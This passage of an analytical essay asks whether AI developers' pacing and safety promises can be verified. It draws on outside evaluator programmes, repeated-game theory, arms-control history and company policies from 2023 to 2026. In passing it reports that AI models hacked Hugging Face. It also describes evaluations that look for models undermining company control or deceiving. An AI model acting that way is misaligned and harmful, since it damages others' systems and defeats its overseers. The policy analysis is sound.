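Fudenberg and Koh suggest that a company could shorten the lag by letting an outside evaluator follow its unreleased models. Their example is METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced AI systems. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, six METR employees have had office space and company hardware at Anthropic since October 2026. They have about the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, but cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

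METR can publish its assessments of risks, incidents and safety practices without prior approval, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. Anthropic can't veto the findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may question in public without revealing what they cover. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access, and those at the lowest of its three levels need permission to publish.

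Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that the company can't publish everything relevant to safety because some of it could help malicious actors or is commercially sensitive, "like compute or training information". A rival would need that compute and training information to know how fast Anthropic was moving.

METR's first report under the arrangement, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, was published on 5 November 2026 and assessed how much AI was accelerating Anthropic's own research. METR says that it could freely share its broadest conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That concern is reasonable, since publishing methods for faster research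 would make the race worse. But the redactions leave rivals relying on METR's judgement, and METR adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

OpenAI announced its own programme on 16 November. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names the four participating organisations as Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. The organisations can publish their findings, but OpenAI may redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, they can see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the task.

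Their tasks are narrower than METR's at Anthropic. Six people from Apollo Research will spend four months looking for signs that models try to undermine the company's control over them (*A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception. METR will assess alignment and monitoring on OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire will study models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

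OpenAI also controls much of what the assessors see. It can withhold information from Apollo Research for security or intellectual property reasons, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). If an employee OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. None of the four organisations can read the company's internal messages, as Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale pointed out in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen these relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but concluded that the programme falls short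 of the "employee-like access" Sam Altman had promised in September. Apollo Research did secure the right to explain publicly how OpenAI limited its work.

A team with METR's access at Anthropic could probably tell whether a large training run had started, and whether researchers were using a new model before the end of the 14-day wait that Amodei promised. It might also learn how the company divides its computing power between customers, safety work and building stronger models. Assessors at OpenAI studying one training run or set of tests would be much less likely to notice that the company had sped up elsewhere. Even assessors with wide access can run out of time. The three outside researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days on site in total, Mother Jones reported, and had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents whose judgement they considered much worse than their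 own.

The existing programmes also have gaps that a company determined to cheat could use. Reports that appear every few months delay detection further, and a company could wait for a six-week visit to end before it speeds up. Each company chooses its own evaluators. None of these arrangements lets anyone inspect a Chinese developer, but Amodei's case for joint restraint depends on reaching an agreement with China.

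Evaluators could still help police an agreement despite redactions, because rivals only need to know whether a company has kept to the limit, not how it trains its models. An evaluator could answer yes or no and reveal very little else, much as a seismograph can detect an explosion without showing how the bomb works. The companies would first have to agree on a limit clear enough for a yes-or-no answer, and let the evaluator publish a "no" without delay.

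## Do promises survive a change of stakes or government? SALT II, New START and the 2015 cyber understanding

A breach can become worth committing if the reward for it grows, even if everyone would notice it at once. Suppose a technical breakthrough raises the payoff from racing alone from 5 to 9. The discount factor *d* required for restraint then rises from 1/2 to (9 − 3)/(9 − 1) = 3/4. Two parties with a *d* of 0.7 would keep the agreement before the breakthrough and break it afterwards, because restraint stops being worthwhile for them once the payoff from racing alone passes about 7.7.

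### Final rounds and foreseeable temptations

If the parties know which round will be the last, their agreement can fail long before that round. Suppose A and B know that they will play exactly ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Both will race in the tenth, because there is no later round in which to punish them. Restraint in the ninth round therefore can't secure restraint in the tenth, so they race in the ninth as well, and the same reasoning applies to each earlier round, back to the first.

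An uncertain ending need not undermine restraint. If each round has a 10% chance of being the last, the game also lasts ten rounds on average, but perfectly patient parties always have a *d* of 0.9, which is enough to sustain restraint. In the stag hunt, even a known ending does no harm, because restraint is still the best reply to restraint in the last round.

People reason backwards less thoroughly than the theory assumes. Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported in 1986 that students who played a ten-round prisoner's dilemma again and again usually cooperated until shortly before the end, but stopped earlier as they gained experience. Pedro Dal Bó's *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future* (2005) compared games of known length with games that ended at random after the same number of rounds on average. People cooperated more when the ending was random.

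A foreseeable rise in temptation has the same effect as a known last round. If parties with a *d* of 0.7 know that the payoff from racing alone will jump to 9 in round ten, they know that restraint will end then. They therefore have no future restraint to protect in round nine, so they race in that round too, and by the same reasoning in every earlier round. If the jump could come in any round, the agreement can last until it happens, provided that the chance of it happening in the next round is below about 29%.

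A single election can leave the other side with enough reason to keep its word, even if the winner will probably abandon the agreement. Suppose both sides have a *d* of 0.8 and B holds an election before the next round. The winner will either openly abandon the agreement for good or keep it for good. If *h* is the chance that it abandons the agreement, A gains 2 by cheating now and loses 8(1 − *h*) on average in later rounds. A should therefore keep its word unless *h* is above 75%.

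### SALT II, 1979 to 1986

On 18 June 1979 President Jimmy Carter and Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II, the treaty from the second round of the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks. It allowed each side 2,400 long-range missile launchers and heavy bombers, falling to 2,250 at the end of 1981. No more than 1,320 of these could be bombers with long-range cruise missiles or launchers for missiles with several independently aimed warheads. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, Carter asked the Senate in January 1980 to delay its vote, and the Senate never approved the treaty. Carter then said the United States would comply as long as the Soviet Union did, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to the Federation of American Scientists.

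Ronald Reagan campaigned against SALT II and won the presidency in 1980. Yet in May 1982 he promised not to undercut the SALT agreements as long as the Soviet Union showed equal restraint. He later said he had wanted to create the right atmosphere for negotiating reductions (Reagan Library, 1986). As new cruise missiles entered service on B-52 bombers, the United States dismantled old Poseidon submarines to stay within the limit.

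SALT II was easy to comply with at first. Reagan complained that it allowed each side 820 land-based launchers for multiple-warhead missiles, when the United States had 550 in 1979 and the Soviet Union about 600. By 1986 the Soviet Union had almost reached that limit, and the number of warheads on its ballistic missiles had risen from about 7,000 to more than 9,000. A sceptic could fairly say that a treaty with so much room for growth hadn't restrained either side much.

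The two governments meanwhile accused each other of cheating. American officials said that the Soviet Union had too many launchers and bombers in total and encrypted test data needed for checking compliance. They said that a radar at Krasnoyarsk violated the separate treaty on missile defences, which the Soviet foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, admitted in 1989. American officials also said that the SS-25 was a second new type of land-based missile, when the treaty allowed only one. Soviet officials replied that it was a modernised version of an older missile. The treaty defined a new type partly by changes of more than 5% in measurements such as the weight a missile could carry, and the two sides disagreed about the figures and never settled the argument. Soviet officials also accused the United States of circumventing SALT II by stationing medium-range missiles in Europe.

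In June 1985 Reagan had another Poseidon submarine dismantled to give the Soviet Union more time, which he called going "the extra mile". On 27 May 1986 he announced that he would in future base American forces on the Soviet threat, not on the SALT limits. The United States would stay within the limits for a few more months because it was retiring two more submarines. On 28 November it put its 131st B-52 with cruise missiles into service without scrapping anything to compensate, exceeding the limit of 1,320. It had kept to the treaty for seven years, according to the Los Angeles Times article *U.S. Breaks SALT II Limit, Deploys 131st Nuclear B-52*.

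Reagan said he abandoned SALT II's limits because of Soviet violations and the treaty's own flaws. He added that the treaty would have expired at the end of 1985 even if the Senate had approved it. Staying within the limits was also about to require more American cuts, because new weapons were arriving faster than old ones wore out. *A Strategy for U.S. SALT II Compliance*, a paper from the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that opposed unconditional compliance, estimated that the United States would have to dismantle missiles carrying between 1,320 and 2,240 warheads by 1991. The Soviet Union would have to give up about 558 missiles, but only 112 of them carried multiple warheads.

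The administration's handling of the submarines shows how far its attitude had shifted. In May it retired two of them, saying they weren't worth refuelling. In November two identical submarines were due for an overhaul, and Reagan's advisers unanimously recommended keeping them, according to the secret *Memorandum From the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Poindexter)*. The memorandum also advised Reagan to act before NATO ministers met in December and to let the Pentagon make the announcement, so that it would not look like a major new decision. These precautions suggest that officials expected political damage.

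Some of that political damage did occur. Fifteen senators from both parties urged Reagan to keep complying, according to the Los Angeles Times article *B-52 Deployment Breaks SALT Pact*. Les Aspin, the Democrat who chaired the House Armed Services Committee, said the breach served only to please the right. John Chafee, a Republican senator, feared it gave Moscow an excuse to restart a missile race that the Soviets could win in the short run.

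But no such race followed. The Soviet government said in December 1986 that it would keep to the limits for the time being, and a year later the two sides signed the INF Treaty. The breach was small, and Reagan had given six months' notice of it. He had also promised not to deploy more launchers and bombers, or more ballistic missile warheads, than the Soviet Union. The Christian Science Monitor's *Understanding the forces behind the SALT II controversy* pointed out that this promise still let the United States add warheads, because the Soviet Union had more of them, and didn't limit the bombs and cruise missiles on each bomber. An agreement between rivals may therefore be less fragile than it would be in a model where any breach ends restraint for good.

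### New START after February 2026

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. In 2021 the two governments extended it for five years, the only extension its text allowed, so they knew from then on that it would end on 5 February 2026.

The theory predicts that parties will cheat before an agreement ends if they know the end date, but there is little evidence that this happened under New START. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in February 2023 Russia suspended its participation, though it said it would keep to the limits. In January 2025 the State Department judged that Russia might have slightly exceeded the warhead limit at times in 2024. But it had "high confidence" that there had been no large-scale breach, according to the Arms Control Association's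 *New START on the Brink*. Either the two sides expected restraint to outlast the treaty, or a few hundred extra warheads were worth too little to tempt them.

On 22 September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. The offer did not include verification. President Trump told a reporter that it "sounds like a good idea to me", according to the Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath*, but his government never formally answered. On the day the treaty expired, he called instead for a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges ‘Modernized’ Treaty*).

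Thomas DiNanno, the American under secretary of state for arms control, said the United States let the limits lapse mainly because New START left out Russia's large stock of tactical nuclear weapons and took no account of China. The Chinese arsenal had grown from about 200 warheads in 2020 to more than 600, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed* (2026). The limits agreed in 2010 thus became less attractive to the United States because of a country that had never signed the treaty. *No Extension of the New START Treaty?* (Schneider, 2026) adds that Russia had stopped implementing the treaty in 2023, so accepting the offer would have bound only the United States.

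American and Russian officials reportedly discussed an informal six-month arrangement in Abu Dhabi just before New START ended. The Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, then said that any extension would have to be formal, although Putin's own offer had been informal. On 11 February the Russian foreign minister, Sergey Lavrov, told parliament that Russia was still keeping to the limits and would continue only as long as the United States did not exceed them. The United States has made no matching promise. Christopher Yeaw of the State Department said in February that the limits no longer bound it, according to RFE/RL.

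Knox (2026), in *Nuclear Weapons Without Limits?*, estimated that the United States and Russia could deploy hundreds more warheads within weeks and double their deployed forces within a few years. To comply with New START, the US Navy had sealed four of the 24 launch tubes on each of its Ohio-class submarines and often loaded missiles with fewer warheads than they could carry, according to The War Zone. Some American analysts want to use this spare capacity. The Atlantic Council's *Why US strategic nuclear forces must expand after New START* (2026) recommends about 2,400 deployed warheads, roughly 55% above the old limit.

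There is no public evidence that either side has exceeded New START's limits. In March the US Air Force tested a Minuteman III missile with more than one unarmed re-entry vehicle, according to Defense Daily's *Two Re-Entry Vehicles Featured In Latest Minuteman III Test, AFGSC Says*, but a test doesn't add a deployed warhead. Six months after the treaty expired, Russia still said it was observing the limits, and Daryl Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, knew of no American breach, according to Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026). This is limited reassurance, because satellites can count silos and submarines, but without inspections or data exchanges neither government can easily tell how many warheads are inside the other's missiles.

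Diplomacy has made little progress. Putin said on 1 October that Russia was ready to talk but had received no answer to its proposals (Vedomosti, *Путин*, 2026). His deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, said later that month that there was no bilateral dialogue at all (Vedomosti, *Рябков*, 2026). On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and agreed to hold talks on reducing nuclear risks (The Korea Times, *Trump, Xi, Putin hold first-ever three-way talks*, 2026), but they announced no concrete agreement on arms (Kang, *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit*).

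Only Russia has made a promise, so the agreement can't explain American restraint, but fear of Russia's response may. Rose Gottemoeller, who negotiated New START for the United States, warned senators in February that Russia could sprint ahead in loading warheads if the United States began to expand. Both governments may also have had other priorities in the first ten months. Putin's offer covered one year, which would have ended in February 2027, while Lavrov's version has no end date. If the repeated-game argument is right, the open-ended version is safer.

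### The 2015 cyber understanding

On 25 September 2015 Presidents Xi Jinping and Barack Obama announced in Washington that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies a commercial advantage. The promise was not a treaty and did not cover ordinary spying, such as the theft of records on about 22 million people from the US government's personnel office, which American officials had traced to China earlier that year. The two governments also set up regular talks between ministers where each could raise complaints.

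The best-known measurement of what happened next is *Red Line Drawn* (2016), a report by the American security company FireEye. It found that the number of networks compromised each month by the Chinese groups FireEye followed had fallen from about 60 in February 2013 to fewer than 10 in May 2016. The decline began around the middle of 2014, and most of it came before the agreement. Von Stein similarly found that countries that accepted the IMF's Article VIII had mostly changed their conduct before they signed.

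American pressure is one explanation. In May 2014 the Justice Department charged five Chinese military officers with hacking American companies. In April 2015 Obama signed an order that allowed sanctions for such hacking, and in August newspapers reported that his officials were preparing to use it against Chinese companies. Xi sent a senior security official, Meng Jianzhu, to Washington in early September, and the two sides reached their understanding shortly before the summit. This sequence suggests that the threat of sanctions led China to agree, but the threat came too late to explain the decline, which started more than a year earlier and fits the date of the indictments better.

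FireEye also pointed to changes within China. Xi was fighting corruption in the armed forces and bringing scattered units under central control. Some military hackers had reportedly been selling stolen secrets on the side. At the end of 2015 he moved much of the army's cyber work into a new Strategic Support Force. On this account, the government wanted fewer freelance thefts for its own reasons and could promise Obama something it was already doing.

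The third explanation is that the hackers became harder to detect. FireEye described the remaining operations as more focused, and a security company can count only the break-ins it finds. Work also passed from the army to the Ministry of State Security, whose contractors tended to be more careful. American prosecutors later alleged that APT10, a group linked to the ministry, had since about 2014 been breaking into companies that manage other firms' computer systems and using them to reach those firms' data. So at least one big campaign continued while the published count was falling. Concealment seems unlikely to explain the whole drop, though, because many of the groups that had been easy to track really did become inactive.

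The 2015 promise at first survived the change of US president. The Trump administration and China reaffirmed it in October 2017. In March 2018, however, the US Trade Representative concluded that China was still stealing commercial secrets by hacking. That November Rob Joyce, a senior official at the National Security Agency, said that China's conduct had worsened over the past year and now went well beyond what the agreement allowed. In December the Justice Department charged two alleged members of the hacking group APT10, and American officials said that China had broken its promise. The Chinese government denied this and accused the United States of large-scale hacking.

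The trade war probably weakened the agreement, because a threat of economic penalties loses force once they are in place. But the Trade Representative published its findings before the main tariffs on Chinese goods took effect in July 2018, so the breach can't have been just a reply to them. China had also adopted a plan in 2015 to become a leader in industries such as semiconductors and aircraft, which made foreign designs in those fields more valuable to it. Nobody has separated these causes convincingly. The record supports, at most, the claim that the understanding and the threats behind it helped keep visible theft low for a year or two.

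### Warning signs

In each case, the process for settling complaints had stopped working before the limit was openly in doubt. American officials said they had raised their SALT II complaints for years, without success, in the joint commission set up to handle them. Inspections under New START stopped almost six years before the treaty expired, and full data exchanges stopped three years before. American and Chinese ministers met regularly about hacking under Obama, but the talks soon lapsed under Trump.

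Outsiders could also see the temptation growing. Reagan named the 131st bomber six months before it entered service, American analysts had been tracking China's new missile silos since 2021, and China published its industrial plan. When an agreement sets a fixed limit while a relevant programme keeps growing, outsiders can roughly predict when somebody will want to leave it.

Governments' statements about the limits were a less reliable sign. Reagan called SALT II fundamentally flawed, and DiNanno said that New START's limits were no longer relevant, but China never renounced its promise about hacking. Changes of government were also a poor guide. For more than four years, Reagan kept limits that he had campaigned against, and Trump's officials renewed an understanding that Obama had negotiated.

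For an agreement to limit AI training runs, the closest equivalent to the 131st bomber would be a data centre under construction that its owner could fill only by exceeding the limit. The other parties would have until it opened to renegotiate.

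## What AI companies did with their own promises, 2023 to 2026

Governments have decades of experience with unenforceable agreements about weapons. AI companies have been making joint promises about safety only since 2023, but they have already signed, revised and withdrawn some of them.

### The White House commitments of July 2023

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight promises to President Joe Biden's White House. Eight more companies joined in September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They promised to *red-team* their models, which means attacking them to find dangerous abilities, and to share what they learned about risks with each other and with governments. They promised to protect their model weights, the files needed to copy a model, and to reward outsiders who reported flaws. They also promised to label AI-made sound and images,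 publish what their models could and couldn't do, study AI's risks to society, and apply AI to problems such as cancer and climate change.

None of the promises limited how fast the companies could build stronger models. The promises were to last until regulation covered the same issues, and nobody set up a way to check whether the companies kept them.

In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions based on their exact wording, and answered them using evidence the companies had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers separately scored all 480 combinations of company and question. They agreed on 76%, and the whole group settled the rest.

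The average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, followed by Anthropic with 80% and Google with 77%. Apple, which had signed less than six months before the cut-off, came last with 13%.

| Promise | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Label AI-made sound and images | 92% |
| Publish capabilities, limits and test results | 64% |
| Study risks to society | 55% |
| Share information about risks | 53% |
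| Red-team models | 35% |
| Apply AI to society's greatest problems | 35% |
| Reward outsiders who report flaws | 34% |
| Protect model weights | 17% or 23% |

The paper gives two averages for model weights because it scores one company, Palantir, at 0% in one place and 100% in another. The top score is less impressive than it looks because half of the companies earned it partly by default, as they made no sound or images to label. The other half still averaged 84%.

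A zero means that Wang and colleagues found no public proof that a company had kept a promise, which does not show that the company broke it. Only one of the eight promises required companies to publish anything, and companies have good reasons not to describe how they guard their most valuable files, so the low score for security is weak evidence that they broke that promise. Eight companies scored zero on rewarding outsiders for reports, which is harder to excuse because a reward that nobody has heard of attracts no reports.

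All 16 companies published what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they had given the government unpublished information. Downs and colleagues would roughly expect this, since companies kept the promises that were least burdensome.

The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the eight that joined in September about 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the early signatories' business practices already fitted the promises better. If so, signing mostly reflected how companies already behaved rather than changing it, as von Stein thought was true of governments that accepted Article VIII. The study has no scores from before July 2023, so it can't test this.

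### The Seoul commitments of May 2024

The next promises could require companies to give up much more. At an AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies, including Zhipu.ai of China, agreed to publish safety frameworks defining when a model's risks would become intolerable. If they couldn't keep the risks below that threshold, they would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all", according to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*. Beth Barnes, the founder of METR, welcomed these thresholds as red lines.

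The full text, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), requires less than the headline suggests. Each company chose its own thresholds, with advice from governments "as appropriate". A company could also change its approach to any of the eight numbered paragraphs, including the one about not deploying a model, as long as it published its reasons. A company whose model had reached its threshold could therefore raise the threshold, explain why, and arguably still be keeping the agreement. Because each company set a different threshold, rivals also had no shared line that they would all agree someone had crossed.

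The most visible result of the Seoul commitments was that more companies published safety frameworks. Anthropic had published the first in 2023, and by early 2026 another 11 companies had one. Not all of these resulted from Seoul, because OpenAI had also adopted its framework in 2023. Publishing a framework is easy to verify and takes little effort, so even a sceptic would expect companies to do it. A much better test is whether a company follows its framework when a threshold would hold up a valuable model, and Anthropic's policy came closest to providing that test.

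### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy defined "AI Safety Levels", each a set of safeguards that Anthropic had to have in place before its models became too capable for the level below. The company committed to pausing training or delaying release whenever it could build stronger models before it could comply with the safeguards they required.

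Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which grew over time, according to *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary by Williams and Freund from the research institute GovAI. The 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From October 2024, Anthropic could also loosen them if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

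Anthropic also loosened other parts of the policy. In October 2024 it extended the time between full assessments of its models from three months to six, because frequent testing had left its teams too little time to improve the tests. In March 2025 it dropped a promise to have tests ready for the next safety level by the time it built models at the current one. On 14 May 2025 it decided that its third level of security, ASL-3, didn't have to stop sophisticated insiders from stealing a model. It put ASL-3 into effect for Claude Opus 4 eight days later. Anthropic gave a reason for each change, and some of the reasons are good, but a rival reading the changes in order would have noticed that the company tended to adjust a requirement when it became inconvenient.

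The policy still seems to have changed what Anthropic did. According to Williams and Freund, Holden Karnofsky, who led work on the policy's third version, stressed how much effort the ASL-3 protections had taken. Anthropic counts this kind of pressure on its staff among the policy's successes. The company is judging itself, but it did build the protections and has kept them.

On 24 February 2026 Anthropic withdrew the promise to pause. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) attributes the change to a collective action problem. It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on with weak safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace and the careful ones would lose their ability to do safety research. Anthropic admitted that this situation "has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for.

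Another reason, according to Williams and Freund, is that the old policy gave Anthropic an incentive to decide that its models hadn't reached a threshold, because reaching one could trigger very expensive safeguards or a pause. The strongest safeguards may also have been impossible to implement. Karnofsky argued that nobody could yet achieve the highest level of security on a scale devised by the research organisation RAND.

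The new policy separates what Anthropic will do whatever its rivals do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. The first list includes keeping the ASL-3 protections. Security strong enough to stop theft by hostile states is now on the second list, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. In place of the promise to pause, the company introduced two kinds of document:

- A *Frontier Safety Roadmap* lists safety goals and reports whether Anthropic has met them. The goals are explicitly not hard commitments.
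- A *Risk Report*, due every three to six months, describes the overall danger from Anthropic's models, including some it has not released, and explains why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks.

If Anthropic justifies going ahead largely by arguing that its rivals are just as dangerous, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust have to approve the report. An outside review is required only if the report covers a "highly capable" model and leaves out information a reader would need to judge the risk.

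### What Anthropic still promises to do about its rivals

An appendix to the policy sets out how Anthropic's commitments depend on its competitors. If Anthropic has or is about to have a highly capable model, and has clear evidence that nobody else will soon catch up, it will delay development until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained. It will end the delay if it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models can make that case themselves, it will delay for as long as it needs to match their safety. It will also try to adopt any better safeguard that a competitor has introduced at similar cost, but won't necessarily delay anything to do so.

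These two promises to delay leave out the most likely kind of race, in which at least one close competitor is careless or Anthropic can't tell whether one is. They also apply late, since AI could be doing much of a company's research before either promise applied. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, a model is highly capable if it could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if automated research has plausibly doubled the pace of AI progress. If AI greatly sped up research but progress stayed at its old pace because other sources of progress had slowed, Anthropic would not count the threshold as crossed.

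In April 2026 Anthropic added that it might also pause in circumstances the appendix doesn't cover. In the July version, the company says it "would strongly consider pausing" to make its models safer, whereas less than three years earlier it had committed to pausing when safeguards fell behind.

### Open revision or quiet breach

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first but later warmed to it. They thought Anthropic had three options if it couldn't put the required safeguards in place. It could pause and fall behind. It could leave the promise in place and use the exception for careless rivals, which would tempt it to argue that its own models added little danger even if they added a lot. Or it could drop the promise and explain why. They preferred the third option because they would rather a company be honest about its constraints than leave in place a commitment it wouldn't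 follow.

OpenAI's conduct in 2026 gives this view some support. It had not confirmed whether the models that hacked Hugging Face had reached the "critical" level at which it had pledged to pause, so its rivals couldn't tell whether it was keeping the pledge. Anthropic's rivals at least know not to count on an automatic pause.

The case against Anthropic is that a promise to pause is useful only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt its business, and Anthropic dropped the promise before that happened. Other companies had modelled their frameworks on Anthropic's, and Williams and Freund worry that some will now drop their own commitments without adopting the new reports. They also say that a pause would have been a credible sign that Anthropic considered the danger serious. A Risk Report in which Anthropic describes an unacceptable risk and then justifies taking it is unlikely to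 have the same effect.

Even so, the withdrawal may not have taught rivals much. Williams and Freund say they were less worried about losing the promise partly because they had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause. If other companies had thought the same, they had little trust to lose. The withdrawal may do more damage to trust in the next promise, because Anthropic had let people believe this one was firmer than its exception allowed.

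The way Anthropic made the change was worse than the change itself. Its policy allows a new version to take effect on the day of publication. Reagan gave six months' notice before exceeding the SALT II limit, so the Soviet Union had time to decide how to respond. A safety policy could include a similar notice period, which would make the promise of some use to a rival even if the rival expected Anthropic to abandon it one day.

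### How other companies treat a careless rival

Like Anthropic, other companies have made promises that depend on their competitors. The table compares the main versions of Anthropic's clause with the frameworks that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published in 2025.

| Policy | Where the company starts | What a rival's conduct can change |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Full safeguards | It may loosen them to stop an imminent global catastrophe |
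| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full safeguards | It may lower them if a rival reaches a threshold without equivalent ones |
| Anthropic, 2026 | A more modest list of its own | It will delay if all relevant rivals are demonstrably safe, or if none is close |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Full safeguards | It may lower them once it has confirmed that a rival has released a dangerous system without comparable ones |
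| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Recommended safeguards | Its adoption of them may depend on whether others adopt similar ones |
| Meta, February 2025 | Thresholds based on what its model uniquely makes possible | A rival's release can make Meta's model less unique |

OpenAI attached the most conditions. It could lower its safeguards only if this didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, it publicly admitted the change, and it stayed more protective than the rival. These conditions are a reasonable attempt to prevent a race to the bottom, but they may only slow it. If every company promised to remain slightly safer than the most careless one, a single careless company could lead all the others to lower their safeguards to just above its level without breaking their promises.

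Under its framework, Meta assesses whether a model would uniquely enable a catastrophe. A model that would previously have counted as too dangerous might therefore pass once a competitor has released something similar, even without a special clause allowing for this.

More importantly, the two policies differ when a company doesn't know how its rivals are behaving. Under its old policy, Anthropic restrained itself unless it learned that somebody else was careless. Under the new one, it promises to match its rivals' restraint only if it has strong evidence that all of them are safe. Suppose two companies would both like to restrain themselves but can't see each other's unreleased models. With the old kind of clause, both hold back, but with the new kind, each waits for proof that the other can't easily give, and both race.

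Under the old clause, Anthropic risked holding back alone while a rival raced in secret. Players in a stag hunt face the same risk, and Anthropic has several rivals. The policy change therefore makes sense for a company that would like everyone to slow down but doesn't trust the others enough to go first. The change also makes evidence about unreleased models much more valuable, because Anthropic's stronger promises now depend on it.

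### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

On 29 September 2026 the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia and the president of OpenAI signed a one-page accord with President Trump. Microsoft's chief executive and Amazon's founder attended the meeting but didn't sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*. Both companies had signed earlier agreements in 2023 and 2024.

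The accord calls for four layers of control, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes each one. Much of what they require was already familiar.

| Layer | What the companies promised | What some of them already did |
|---|---|---|
| Internal controls | Monitor models in training and use, especially for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from breaking into other systems | Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI had published evidence of red-teaming by the end of 2024 |
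| Internal team | Check that the controls work and fix any problems | Anthropic had an officer responsible for its safety policy |
| External auditor or evaluator | Assess whether the controls work as intended | The same five companies had used outside testers, and Anthropic had promised a yearly outside review of its procedures |
| Independent board committee | Receive reports from the team and the auditor and see that the company acts on them | OpenAI's board had set up a safety committee in 2024 |

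The accord usefully goes further than the 2023 promises by adding an auditor. Red-teaming looks for dangers in a model, whereas the auditor is supposed to check whether the company's own controls work and report to board members who can overrule the managers. This probably changed little at Anthropic and OpenAI. It may require bigger changes at Nvidia and Meta, which scored 50% and 67% for their 2023 promises, and at xAI, which never made them.

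But the text leaves out almost everything that would make it an agreement about pacing. It doesn't limit the speed of development or the power of any model, set penalties, or require the companies to publish what their auditors find. It originally had no deadlines either. There is no common auditor or testing method, so six companies could choose six evaluators with different standards and all report that their controls were satisfactory.

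Wang and colleagues recommended in 2025 that future commitments be precise, suited to each company's role and publicly verifiable. They suggested, for example, that each company report, six months after signing, what it had done. The accord follows little of this advice. Nvidia, which mainly makes chips, signed the same text as the companies that build the leading models, and nobody outside the companies is entitled to see the results.

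The signatories disagreed about what they had achieved. Basu (2026) reported in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* that Dario Amodei called the accord only "a start", while David Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were taking responsibility for safety. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said trust and innovation did not conflict.

In the first two months, there was little evidence that the accord itself had changed anything. Anthropic and OpenAI gave outside evaluators more access in October and November, which fits the third layer, but both had promised this before the signing. Then on 3 December, members of the government's AI task force met the signatories and agreed on dates. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies will form their internal teams and hire external auditors by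 31 December 2026. They committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and "will aim" to have their board committees review compliance by the same day. *EUA*, from the Brazilian news site TNOnline, adds that they will coordinate the work through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, and publish a timetable for the technical controls by the end of December.

Deadlines make the accord easier to check, because an outsider can ask each company on 1 January who its auditor is. They also show how little of the accord was already in place, since a company that had an auditor wouldn't need a deadline to hire one. Everything due so far concerns how companies are organised, so a company could meet all of these deadlines without slowing the training of its next model.

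### Did anyone pay for retreating?

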